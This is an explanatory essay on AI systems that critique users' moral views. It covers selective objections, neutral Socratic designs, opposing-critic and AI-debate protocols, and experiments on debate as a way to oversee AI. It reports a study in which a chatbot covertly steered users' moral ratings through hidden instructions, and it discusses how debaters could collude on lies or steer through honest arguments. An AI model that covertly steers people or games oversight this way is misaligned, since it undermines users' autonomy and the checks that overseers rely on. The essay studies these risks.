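# Multi-critic and adversarial designs for balanced AI moral critique

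## How the choice of objections can steer a moral view

An AI moral critic is an AI system that raises objections to a person's moral views without having to give a verdict of its own. The person states a commitment, which is a moral judgement or principle they hold. The critic replies with a counterexample (a case where the commitment gives an answer the person cannot accept) or an inconsistency (a set of commitments that cannot all be true). The person then defends, amends or drops the commitment. The idea comes from philosophical work on "moral enhancement", the attempt to make people better at moral thinking or behaviour. A general-purpose chatbot can now act as a moral critic after a one-line instruction.

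An AI that raises objections to a user's moral views seems safer than one that advises the user what to do. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) discusses two proposals for software that takes in a user's values and recommends an act. He complains that the user only has to accept or reject the recommendation, without needing to understand how it follows from those values. An objection requires much less trust because the user can assess it herself. If a critic points out that a ban on lying would forbid misleading a murderer about where his victim is hiding, she can see that it would and decide whether that is intolerable. The critic's own values, if it has any, therefore seem not to matter.

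That check covers only the objections the critic raises, not the ones it leaves out. Every critic has a selection rule, a stated or unstated procedure for picking its objections from all those available, and the user normally sees only the objections it picks. The result can be selective critique, in which every objection may be sound but the choice of targets pushes the user in one direction.

### One user, two critics

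Suppose a user holds three commitments:

1. We owe distant strangers a great deal.
2. Family comes first.
3. Lying is wrong even when it helps.

Many people hold all three, and each faces well-known counterexamples. Suppose a user who holds them gets a critic that raises objections only to the second. It starts with a manager who promotes his cousin over a better candidate. She agrees that this is unfair and narrows her view to say that family comes first outside work. Next comes a father who buys his daughter a second car with money that would have saved a stranger's child. She narrows her view again, to cases where the needs are comparable. Then the critic asks about a brother she hasn't spoken to in twenty years and a neighbour who has helped her every week, and why blood should count at all. By now she treats family as little more than a tiebreaker. The critic hasn't challenged her view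 about strangers, and she ends up close to impartial ethics, on which everyone's interests count equally.

A different critic objects only to the first commitment. It argues that if strangers' needs bind the user, they still bind her after each donation, until she is nearly as poor as the people she helps. She retreats to the view that she owes strangers a great deal, but not everything. The critic then describes a doctor who saves hundreds of lives abroad while her own children grow up without her, and the user decides that duties to strangers begin once one's own people are secure. Finally, the critic notes that millions of others could help equally well and asks why the duty should fall on her, and she concludes that strangers should get whatever is left over.

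She could check all six objections, and she would be right to concede something to each. The two conversations still leave her in opposite places. (A critic that worked only on lying would take her somewhere else again, since every exception for a good outcome makes it easier to say that outcomes decide everything.)

Suppose, for illustration, that she starts 80% confident in each of the three commitments, and that a good objection lowers her confidence in a commitment by 20 points. If she hears one objection to each, she ends at 60/60/60, less sure of all three but with the same balance among them. If she hears only the objection to family, she ends at 80/60/80. That objection is equally good in both cases, so the change in balance comes from leaving out the other two.

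In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people about two trolley problems in which one death would save five. One involved diverting a runaway trolley with a switch, and the other involved pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Each participant then read aloud a ChatGPT counterargument to whichever judgement they had given. On the switch case 32% reversed their judgement, and on the footbridge case 37% did. The team had prepared an argument for each side of each dilemma, and participants saw the one that opposed their judgement. If everyone had seen only the arguments against the sacrifice, the same texts would presumably have pushed the whole group towards rejecting it.

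The reversal rates may overstate the effect of the counterarguments, because no group answered twice without reading one, and some people may have had second thoughts anyway. The study also did not compare the model's arguments with a human's. Tamura and colleagues, borrowing an explanation from Landes and colleagues, suggest that people look for an obvious flaw in a model's output and, if they find none, defer to what seems good enough. This matters for the safety argument because a one-sided set of objections can pass that test if each objection is sound.

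### Which claim should go?

An inconsistency might seem to leave less room for steering, since the material comes from the user herself. It leaves at least as much. Suppose a flood abroad has left families without clean water. The user has 2,000 euros in savings, which her brother needs this week for the deposit on a flat. Her employer would advance her another 2,000, but only for medical bills. If she sends her savings, she lets her brother down. If she invents an illness and sends the advance, she lies. If she sends nothing, she ignores people in far greater need. Call the commitments $S$ (strangers), $F$ (family) and $L$ (lying), and read each strictly enough to settle this case. Then the case shows that

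$$\neg(S \wedge F \wedge L)$$

and nothing more: at least one of the three has to give way. The same fact can appear as any of three valid arguments:

- $S$ and $L$, therefore not $F$. "You want to help the flood victims and you won't lie, so how can your brother come first?"
- $F$ and $L$, therefore not $S$. "You won't fail your brother and you won't lie, so do you really owe these strangers so much?"
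- $S$ and $F$, therefore not $L$. "You have two urgent duties and one harmless lie would meet both, so what is wrong with the lie?"

When three of a user's moral commitments seem to contradict each other, a critic can word the objection in several logically equivalent ways. The user can check the version she hears and find no fault in it, even though its wording treats two of her commitments as fixed and calls only the third into question. The critic may or may not mention that she could instead treat the commitments as considerations to be weighed, in which case they conflict here without contradicting each other.

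Philosophers who are optimistic about this kind of reasoning tend to let the reasoner choose which judgement to revise. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examines Kumar and Campbell's account, on which a person who finds that she has judged like cases differently must accept the inconsistency or revise "the less tenable response". Which response seems less tenable may depend on presentation. In an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman that the paper discusses, people were more likely to rate pushing a man and flipping a switch as equivalent when they read the push case first. Reading it first moved their rating of the switch case by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, and psychologists disagree about its cause, which may have little to do with people noticing an inconsistency. Still, it suggests that the order in which people read the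 same cases can affect which judgement they revise.

### Neighbouring kinds of influence

Selective critique differs from lying, though the two are easy to confuse. A fact-checker can catch a false statement but could find no errors in a selective critique, because the fault lies in the set of objections rather than in any single sentence.

Open persuasion differs in another way. A campaigner or a defence lawyer also picks arguments for one side, but the audience knows which side and can discount accordingly. People who ask for criticism expect a test of their views, and have no obvious reason to apply a discount. Nor is selective critique the same as flattery, where a chatbot tells users what they would like to hear. The two critics above contradict the user from start to finish. (They can overlap: a critic that spares the commitments a user is proudest of flatters her by omission.)

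The choice of objections can steer a moral view without anyone intending it. A critic might target partiality towards family because its training text contains more essays against partiality than against impartial ethics. A developer might reward the objections that most often change people's minds, which would train the critic to target the commitments people defend worst. Famous counterexamples may also come up more often than obscure ones of equal force.

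Someone could also steer a moral view on purpose. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues gave 53 people a series of five-minute chats, half of them about dubious acts such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. In that half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any immorality rating above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and raise any rating below it, and it ended each reply with an open question. Among the 26 participants whose ratings allowed a comparison in both directions, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both shifts persisted two weeks later. Participants rated this chatbot about as convincing as one that chatted about topics like cats and dogs, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that nobody noticed the steering.

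The starting rating set the direction of the push, so extreme ratings drifting back towards the middle would look much like an effect of the chatbot. The control ratings stayed flat on average, but that average combines high and low starting ratings, whose drifts could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule out this explanation. The experiment also can't separate the effect of selecting sound points from that of other tactics the chatbot may have used. It does support the more general claim that a short, question-led conversation can steer people in a direction they don't report noticing.

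### The neutral Socratic assistant

Lara's alternative to the advisers was SocrAI, a critic designed not to steer users toward any particular moral view. He based it on an assistant he had devised with Jan Deckers in 2020. The user proposes a tentative answer to a moral problem, and SocrAI questions it in the manner of Socrates, asking whether it fits the facts, whether its concepts are clear, whether the argument follows, and how it fares against the main ethical theories. Lara takes these standards partly from Schaefer and Savulescu's *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, and calls them procedural because they concern how a person reasons and presuppose no particular moral values.

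Lara wants the assistant to be neutral about values because, he argues, if a designer's values heavily direct the dialogue, the values a user holds at the end are not distinctly hers. To limit emotional influence, he adds that the assistant should have no human or animal form and should not imitate the user's moods. It should also present the widest possible range of positions that pass the procedural tests. Volkman and Gabriels have since objected to the neutrality claim itself, for reasons that belong with the discussion of critics drawn from moral traditions.

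Even if the standards are perfectly neutral, though, they only determine whether a question is admissible, not which admissible question SocrAI should ask next. All six objections in the example above would pass, so SocrAI could hold either of those conversations without breaking its rules. The standards also leave open how to resolve inconsistencies. *Procedural Moral Enhancement* counts openness to revision among the marks of reliable moral judgement. A user with that virtue will be ready to give something up when her intuitions clash, but being open to revision doesn't determine which intuition she gives up.

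Lara expects that requiring consistency, precision and factual support would by itself rule out many of the most widely accepted moral positions. If so, most users hold several commitments that would fail these tests, and in a conversation of ordinary length the order of questions determines which ones fail. Lara also sees no problem if SocrAI learns from experience to let a user's imprecision pass and follow her argument to its end, because she may learn more that way. This may be good teaching, but SocrAI would then be choosing which objections to raise by a learned rule that nobody has written down.

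The design's promise to present the widest range of options comes closest to a remedy, but an assistant still has to put those options in some order and give some more time than others. Lara would also let the user pause to ask where the data behind a question came from and how authoritative it is, but the user wouldn't learn from the answer why the assistant had chosen that question over another.

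### What current models do with opinion questions

The problem is worse if language models don't raise the full range of arguments by default, and Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think they don't in *Confirming Our Biases?*. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and ran each ten times on six models. Every prompt stated a belief and asked for a yes or no with brief reasons. Half also told the model to focus either on reasons that supported the user's view or on reasons that challenged it.

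Adas and colleagues report that, on opinion topics, the models drew selectively on existing arguments and often disregarded opposing ones. When asked whether the Second World War was justified, the models supported a "yes" by citing the need to stop aggressive totalitarian regimes and a "no" by citing civilian deaths and nuclear weapons. This pattern is relevant to selective critique because both sets of reasons are respectable. It is also the paper's weakest finding, since it rests on a few examples rather than a count, and requiring a yes or no answer encourages a one-sided defence.

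In their yes-or-no answers, models followed explicit instructions to support or challenge 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the topic, where 50% would mean no effect. The user's stated belief alone had much less effect, with 43% to 57% of answers agreeing with it. Higher reasoning effort made no systematic difference. The effect of instructions matters more for a moral critic, because an instruction to challenge turns a chatbot into a critic. On abortion, models complied 91% of the time when the user called abortion justified and 66% when the user called it unjustified. These figures pool requests for support and for challenge. Users who make the same request may therefore get different levels of compliance depending on their views.

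These models are no longer the newest, and the prompts never gave a model several commitments to choose between. A direct test would present several commitments, ask for criticism without further guidance, and count how often the model criticized each one.

### Four safeguards

Researchers have proposed four safeguards against a one-sided rule for selecting objections. Each has to avoid false balance, which means presenting positions as equally well supported when they are not. The first is opposing critics, where two or more AI critics argue for incompatible conclusions to the same person so that each can raise what the others leave out. The second is an ensemble of tradition-based critics, which shows the user objections from several moral traditions, such as Kantian and Confucian ethics, with each critic arguing from one. The third is user control, which lets the person decide which commitments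 are examined. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes an example, a prototype called CONSIDER, in which the user picks an issue from a curated list and confirms a summary of her own position before an AI agent argues against it. The fourth is disclosure, which tells the user how the critic chose its objections.

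## Opposing critics: how two selective advocates can check each other

A critic that attacks only the user's commitment to family would steer her less if a second critic defended that commitment in front of her. Courts have long relied on the same principle. With AI critics it can take at least three forms, and they don't all fix the same fault:

- Opposing critics argue for and against the user's view. She is the judge, meaning the person who hears both and forms a view.
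- A critic with a cross-examiner raises objections to her view, while a second AI looks for faults in those objections. The cross-examiner doesn't have to defend her view.
- A single opponent argues with the user, who has to defend her view herself.

Only opposing critics directly address what a critic leaves out. A cross-examiner would catch an unsound objection, but all six objections in the earlier example about family and strangers were sound, so it would have let them through. With a single opponent, the user has to notice what is missing, even though she is the person the omissions mislead.

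### What one side hides, the other has reason to reveal

The theory behind opposing critics comes from economics. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, a party can withhold facts but can't invent them, because the listener can verify whatever she receives. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. Every figure on the chart may be correct, but the buyer doesn't know which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

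How much this matters depends on the listener. A sceptical listener infers something from silence. Suppose sellers know their product's quality, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. If buyers assume an unproven product is average, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 will prove it. Buyers can now infer that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, so they lower their estimate to 2, and sellers with a 3 prove theirs. The estimate then drops to 1.5 and sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their quality. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't require a rival to expose the seller, and Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated and well informed. But the listener has to know that the number exists, that the seller knows it, and that the seller wants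 it to look high.

A naive listener forms her view from what she has heard and doesn't consider what she hasn't. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties isn't generally enough for such a listener. It can be enough if their interests conflict sharply, because any fact that would change her mind then helps one of them, and that party will present it even if she doesn't know to ask for it.

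Carried over to AI critics, the argument for the naive listener needs five premises:

1. The user can verify each point a critic makes.
2. Between them, the critics know every consideration that matters.
3. Whenever the user is about to settle on a view that the full set of considerations wouldn't support, at least one critic gains by producing what she is missing.
4. Each critic has room to say everything that helps its side.
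5. The user weighs the points correctly once she has them.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments, senders often withheld unfavourable facts and receivers stayed too optimistic about whatever was missing. Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* added competing senders and found that unravelling was still incomplete. A moral critic's users have even less information than a buyer in a laboratory, because they don't know how many objections exist and often can't tell which way the critic leans. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* models roughly this kind of adviser, who may be honest or have an agenda, and who can't lie but can choose what to present. A rival critic therefore has to work for listeners who aren't sceptical on their own, so the argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4.

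### Six against, two for

A woman has inherited her mother's house under the will. Before dying, her mother told her, and nobody else, that she wanted the woman's brother to have it. The woman thinks she may keep the house. Six considerations count against her view:

- It was her mother's last wish that he should have it.
- She told her mother she would see to it.
- Her brother gave up his job to nurse their mother.
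- He rents, and she already owns a flat.
- He has asked her whether their mother said anything, so she would have to lie to him.
- In his place, she would expect to get the house.

Two facts count in favour. Her mother had a year to change the will and didn't, and the woman has paid for the repairs for a decade.

To put numbers on this, assume that the eight considerations are independent and equally strong, that each doubles the odds for its side, and that she starts at even odds. The full set then puts the odds at $2^{6-2} = 16$ to 1 against keeping the house, or about 94%. If she is a naive listener, she ends up here:

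| What she hears | Points against | Points for | Her confidence that she shouldn't keep the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the critic against, no limit | 6 | 0 | 98% |
| Only the critic for, no limit | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Both critics, no limit | 6 | 2 | 94% |
| Both critics, two points each | 2 | 2 | 50% |

With no limit, two completely one-sided critics together give her the right answer, as the theory predicts. If each can make only two points, they leave her exactly where she started. The limit also takes away the advantage of being sceptical. If she knew that there were eight considerations and heard six from an unlimited critic, she could work out that the other two pointed the other way. Under the limit, she learns only that each side has at least two points, so the number against could be anything from two to six.

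The second critic can even make things worse. If the critic against had spoken alone, with its limit of two points, she would have ended at 80%, which is closer to 94% than 50% is, though she couldn't have known in advance that this was the better critic to hear. Kartik, Lee and Suen, in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, find that an extra sender can leave even a rational listener worse off when disclosing verifiable information is costly, but for a different reason, which is that each sender discloses less when others disclose more. The discussion of false balance covers how a 2-to-2 display misleads people.

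Real products will have to limit how many arguments they show, since few people want to read them all. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) studies how well a listener can decide after hearing only some of the arguments. In its model, each of five equally weighted aspects favours one of two debaters. The debaters know all five and can't lie. The listener hears two arguments in total and wants to side with the debater favoured by the majority of aspects. If each debater makes one argument and the listener simply counts, the result is a tie in 30 of the 32 possible situations, and tossing a coin would give the wrong answer in about 15 of them.

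The best rule of this kind gets only three cases wrong. One debater speaks first, and the rule fixes in advance which replies count as an answer to each argument. An opponent who replies with anything else loses, so the listener can infer something from the choice of reply about aspects that nobody has mentioned. People seem to do a little of this informally. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals, and to pick the best reply to evidence that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half chose Manila, the closest city to Bangkok, over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although distance has no bearing on the question. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that replying with any other city sounds like admitting that education got worse in Manila too. In the same way, if one critic points out that the brother nursed their mother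 and the other starts talking about repairs, the woman may conclude that the second critic has no answer about the nursing.

The three-mistake rule would be hard to build a product on because it is an arbitrary-looking table, and Glazer and Rubinstein expect people to use rules they can state easily in ordinary language. In their cities example, the best such rule (answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city outside the Far East with another city outside it) makes seven mistakes.

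They also mention a mechanism that makes no mistakes. One debater has to list three aspects that he claims are in his favour, and the other wins only if he can show that one of them isn't. In the house example, the critic against would have to list five considerations, a majority, and the defender would win by refuting any one of them. The critic has six to choose from and can therefore list five that the defender can't refute. The woman learns which side has the majority after checking at most one point. The defender is acting as a cross-examiner here, which shows that a cross-examiner can help with omission after all if the critic has to make a claim about the whole set.

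### The case for AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against each other. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

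Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents advising a traveller on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller had thought of none of this, and each missing fact came from the agent that gained by it. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning is similar, but their parties can only hide things. Irving and colleagues' agents can also make things up, so the rival has to expose both omissions and fabrications.

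The argument for why a short exchange can settle a large question is easiest to see with two statements. Let $H(q,x,y)=1$ mean that the judge accepts Alice's answer to question $q$ after hearing her statement $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she can say something that survives every possible reply. The judge hears only one reply. But if Bob is good at this, it will be his best one, so Alice's win is evidence about all the replies he didn't make. More rounds add more alternating quantifiers. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can use such a game to settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to go well beyond what the judge could settle alone. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and make no such promise for human judges.

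An argument that nobody has refuted may still be wrong if refuting it takes too much work. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) identifies obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can pin down, as a possible obstacle on harder questions. The 2018 theory also assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. These protocols apply to reasoning that someone could write out as instructions for a machine, with human judgement consulted at particular steps, and few people could write out their views on inheritance that way.

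Two other features of the proposal fit moral criticism badly. First, Irving and colleagues let each agent choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend something false. Opposing critics have assigned sides, so the woman would get a defence of keeping the house even if the model would find almost nothing to say for it when asked neutrally.

The other is that a debate under optimal play follows a single line of argument, and an agent that switches to another loses. This keeps the exchange short, but the case against keeping the house has six separate points, and a debate that went deep into whether a deathbed wish overrides a will could leave the other seven considerations unexamined. Irving and colleagues raise this worry themselves. They suggest that one agent could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, much like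 the list mechanism above. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but may not work otherwise.

### Do moral arguments meet the premises?

The woman can easily verify some of what the critics tell her, such as whether her brother gave up his job, but no record will settle whether nursing a parent gives a child a claim to the house. She can test that idea against other cases, for instance by asking whether a hired nurse would have such a claim. This is a real check, and it is why objections seem safer than advice. But two careful people can run it and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake that a rival critic could expose. The critics can therefore exaggerate how much a consideration matters, which a salesman can't do with an audited figure.

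This weakens premise 1 without making the rival useless. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) note that consulting several senders can help in theory even when the listener can't verify what they report. But those models still assume there is a fact to report, and in moral disputes people disagree about whether there is one. Irving and colleagues raise a related doubt about the judge, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They admit it's easy to think that debate works for telling a cat from a dog while doubting that it works for complex moral questions. They propose choosing a domain where people's unaided answers are prone to bias and checking whether a second or third round of debate reduces that bias. To run this test on a dispute like the one over the house, someone would first have to say which answers are biased.

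Premise 3 requires the critics' interests to conflict. In Irving and colleagues' game, the reward creates that conflict, so one network can play both sides, as when a Go program trains against itself. Irving and colleagues favour identical weights because a much stronger agent might get away with lies its opponent can't refute. They also warn against softening the contest by rewarding both agents for honesty. Without an independent definition of honesty to train on, the two agents could settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

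A product that just instructs one chatbot to argue for a position and another to argue against it has no such reward. Nothing penalises the defender for leaving out its best point, and one chatbot may argue its side less fully than the other. The uneven compliance that Adas and colleagues found in models asked about abortion supports this concern. A pair of critics built on such a model could look evenly matched even though one made a weaker case than it could have.

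A critic can also win its argument honestly while pushing the user towards something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove a version of this in a mathematical model based on one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols. One agent reports a long series of probabilities, and the other may dispute any of them. Because the verifier tolerates small errors, the reporting agent can shift each number slightly and still win. These shifts add up, so the information it passes on about an unrelated hypothesis can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking several rounds together leaves less room for this but doesn't eliminate it. Holland and colleagues measure only what could in principle be learned from the transcript, and their model doesn't include a human reader.

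The same could plausibly happen in a moral argument. The critic against keeping the house could choose only arguments that appeal to duties within families, or only arguments about who would benefit most. Either set might win, but the first would make the woman more partial to her relatives in general and the second would make her less so. A defender whose task concerns only the house has no reason to object.

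Both critics might omit the same consideration because neither is aware of it. If their training text contains little about what families owe to carers, neither copy will bring up the nursing, and the woman can't infer anything from their silence on a point she has never thought of. Using two different models should help if their training differs, but the critics would lose the equal strength that comes with identical weights.

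Or both critics might know of the consideration but have no reason to mention it. Suppose a widow has rented the ground floor for thirty years and would lose her home if either sibling sold. This is a reason to let her stay, but it has little to do with which sibling should own the house. Mentioning it helps neither critic's case, so sharper competition between them won't lead either one to raise it. The debate would need a third critic with a different conclusion to defend, or a question that allowed more than two options.

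### CONSIDER: one opponent with a fixed position

The Oxford prototype CONSIDER uses a single opponent. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* explains that CONSIDER is for polarised disputes, such as those over abortion or immigration, in which coherent sets of values support opposing positions. Its stated aim is to clarify the user's values, and its designers don't count it as a success if users become more moderate. This aim follows from John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view may be wholly or partly right and that, even if it is wrong, engaging with it helps people understand their own.

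A conversation has five stages, which separate AI agents (all running on Meta's Llama 3) handle in turn:

1. The user picks a topic from the list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a particular war was justified. The designers fear that an abstract question wouldn't feel like a real disagreement.
2. An agent asks what she believes, which values or reasons lie behind it, and how strongly she holds it. It writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects.
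3. A different agent reads the confirmed summary and writes an opposing profile, made up of core values, commitments the opponent won't give up, specific claims, and the main reason for rejecting her position.
4. A disagreement agent receives both documents and argues with her from the profile. Its instructions tell it to ground its counterarguments in the opposing values, reflect her reasoning back to her, and work out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values come first.
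5. Further models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement, disagreement and possible agreement, assess how far she acknowledged uncertainty, and rate how prominent themes such as autonomy, harm and fairness were.

The agent in stage 3 fixes the opposing profile before the argument starts because chatbots tend to adapt to the person they are talking to. If one agent made up the opposition as it went along, the user's wording and assumptions would gradually shape it. She might end up arguing against the reverse of her own position, or against an opponent that conceded whenever she objected. A written profile gives the disagreement agent a set position to defend and keeps the user from steering the opposition, perhaps without noticing, towards the version she finds easiest to answer.

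But a fixed profile moves most of the choice of objections to stage 3, where one agent picks one opponent out of many, so the choice still isn't neutral. Someone who supports legal abortion could face a religious opponent or a secular one worried about disability discrimination, and the two would attack different commitments. The design also has no rival to point out what the profile leaves out. In the economic theory's terms, the user is both the judge and one of the interested parties, and she probably knows less than the other party.

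Sixteen experts tested CONSIDER in February 2026, and the paper draws seven risks from their seminar. The one closest to selective critique is homogeneity of values, where the opposing views seem diverse but may come from a narrow range of moral outlooks. The paper suggests testing models for political and moral bias and drawing on a wider range of people in the later stages of training. Another risk is belief offloading, where users let the system do part of their moral thinking. The paper locates this mainly in stage 2, where a user might gradually replace her own description of her values with the system's. She can correct the system's summary, but this is only a partial check because she has to notice that the wording has shifted.

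Another risk is displacement, in which users come to prefer arguing with an AI, which has no social consequences, to arguing with people. The designers therefore present CONSIDER as preparation for human conversations. A broader risk is techno-solutionism, in which such tools encourage people to treat social and political problems as technical ones. The experts also discussed psychological harm, since challenging views that are part of someone's identity can cause distress, particularly in people with existing mental health problems. The paper recommends that future versions detect distress and adjust the intensity of the exchange.

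The remaining two risks concern whether a user can judge a view while defending it. In the entrenchment paradox, she experiences the challenge as an attack and becomes more convinced of her view. In play-to-win engagement, she treats the conversation as a contest. An opponent that never concedes a point invites her to compete, while one that concedes too easily doesn't test her view. CONSIDER's reflective questions should discourage her from competing, but its designers control the agent's behaviour only through written prompts and haven't yet measured its effect on users. The prototype also can't look anything up, so if she cites a false statistic, the agent can ask what would follow if it were true but has no source to correct it.

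## What experiments with opposing AI advocates have found

Most experiments on opposing AI advocates have used questions with checkable answers. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI advocate. If judges are right more often after debate, the second advocate has helped.

Early results favoured debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges made fewer errors with debate than with a lone consultant, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. However, they were answering reading-comprehension questions, on which few people have a prior opinion, whereas people who use a moral critic already hold views on the issues, sometimes strongly.

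### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong prior beliefs. They screened 650 people in the United States and chose 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. For each claim, a judge answered true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and then spent three rounds questioning either one or two advocates before answering again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every advocate and had sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these results:

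| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. The gap was much larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them worse.

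These figures are for COVID-19 claims. The NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements on climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The COVID-19 figure is 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was apparently smaller.

The consultancy sessions also show how a lone critic can affect judges' accuracy. In 223 of them, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, much as a moral critic would. Judges switched answers 75% of the time when they had started out wrong and 51% of the time when they had started out right, so the consultant was more persuasive when it was arguing for the right answer. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so accuracy still fell, from 62.8% to 58.7%.

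Overall, about 60% of judges switched when the consultant opposed them, compared with about 14% when it agreed with them. By these figures, judges who faced opposition switched more often than they resisted, although Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement frequently triggers resistance.

With two advocates, judges changed their answers in only 24% to 28% of sessions, and the changes were better ones. Debate helped most by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate helped less when judges were confidently wrong. Among those who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, 33% corrected it after debate and 42% after consultancy. That gap may be noise, or it may arise because one advocate in a debate defends the judge's mistake. Many users of a moral critic will likewise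 be confident in their views.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy, with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the judge's confidence in answer $i$, as a fraction, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence, which is uninformative, would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than this after debate and worse after consultancy. Both groups were overconfident, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence.

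The design favours debate in two ways. The consultant had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant would usually argue for the answer it rates as more likely. And in every debate, one of the two advocates was defending the correct answer. The debaters also relied heavily on a kind of evidence that moral critics often lack. Two AI raters found that debaters cited conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, more than consultants did.

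In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. They had GPT-4o adopt personas that matched the human judges' demographics and COVID-19 beliefs. With debate, these persona judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Every kind of AI judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Rahman and colleagues see these results as promising for supervising AI systems.

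For moral critique, it matters more whether an AI judge reacts as its human counterpart would. After debate, the persona judges gave the same answer as their human counterparts 66% of the time, and the model without a persona did so 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Developers therefore can't learn how a pair of critics affects users by testing it on simulated users.

### When both advocates are wrong

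In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako ran experiments in which both advocates could be wrong. The advocates wrote solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, then defended them before a judge, who could accept both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5-mini argued before a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B argued before Qwen3-4B. Elasky and Nakasako also ran consultancy versions, in which the advocates explained their solutions without replying to anyone. One version had two consultants, so comparing it with the main experiments isolates the effect of letting the two sides argue with each other.

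Debate did worse than the matching consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. The clearest failure came on the programming tasks, when two GPT-5-mini advocates each offered a solution. The judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when it also read separate explanations, and 90% when it read a debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 62% of the time with separate explanations and 11% of the time with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right.

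Such cases were uncommon in these tasks, because both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds. They may be much more common in ethics. Suppose one critic tells the woman who inherited her mother's house that she must hand it over, and the other tells her that she may keep it and owes her brother nothing. The best answer might be that she keeps the house and lets him live in it for as long as he likes. Neither critic has a reason to suggest this, and the better they argue, the more it will seem that she has to choose between them. Telling her that she may reject both might not be enough, since the judges in these experiments had that option and seldom used it when they should have.

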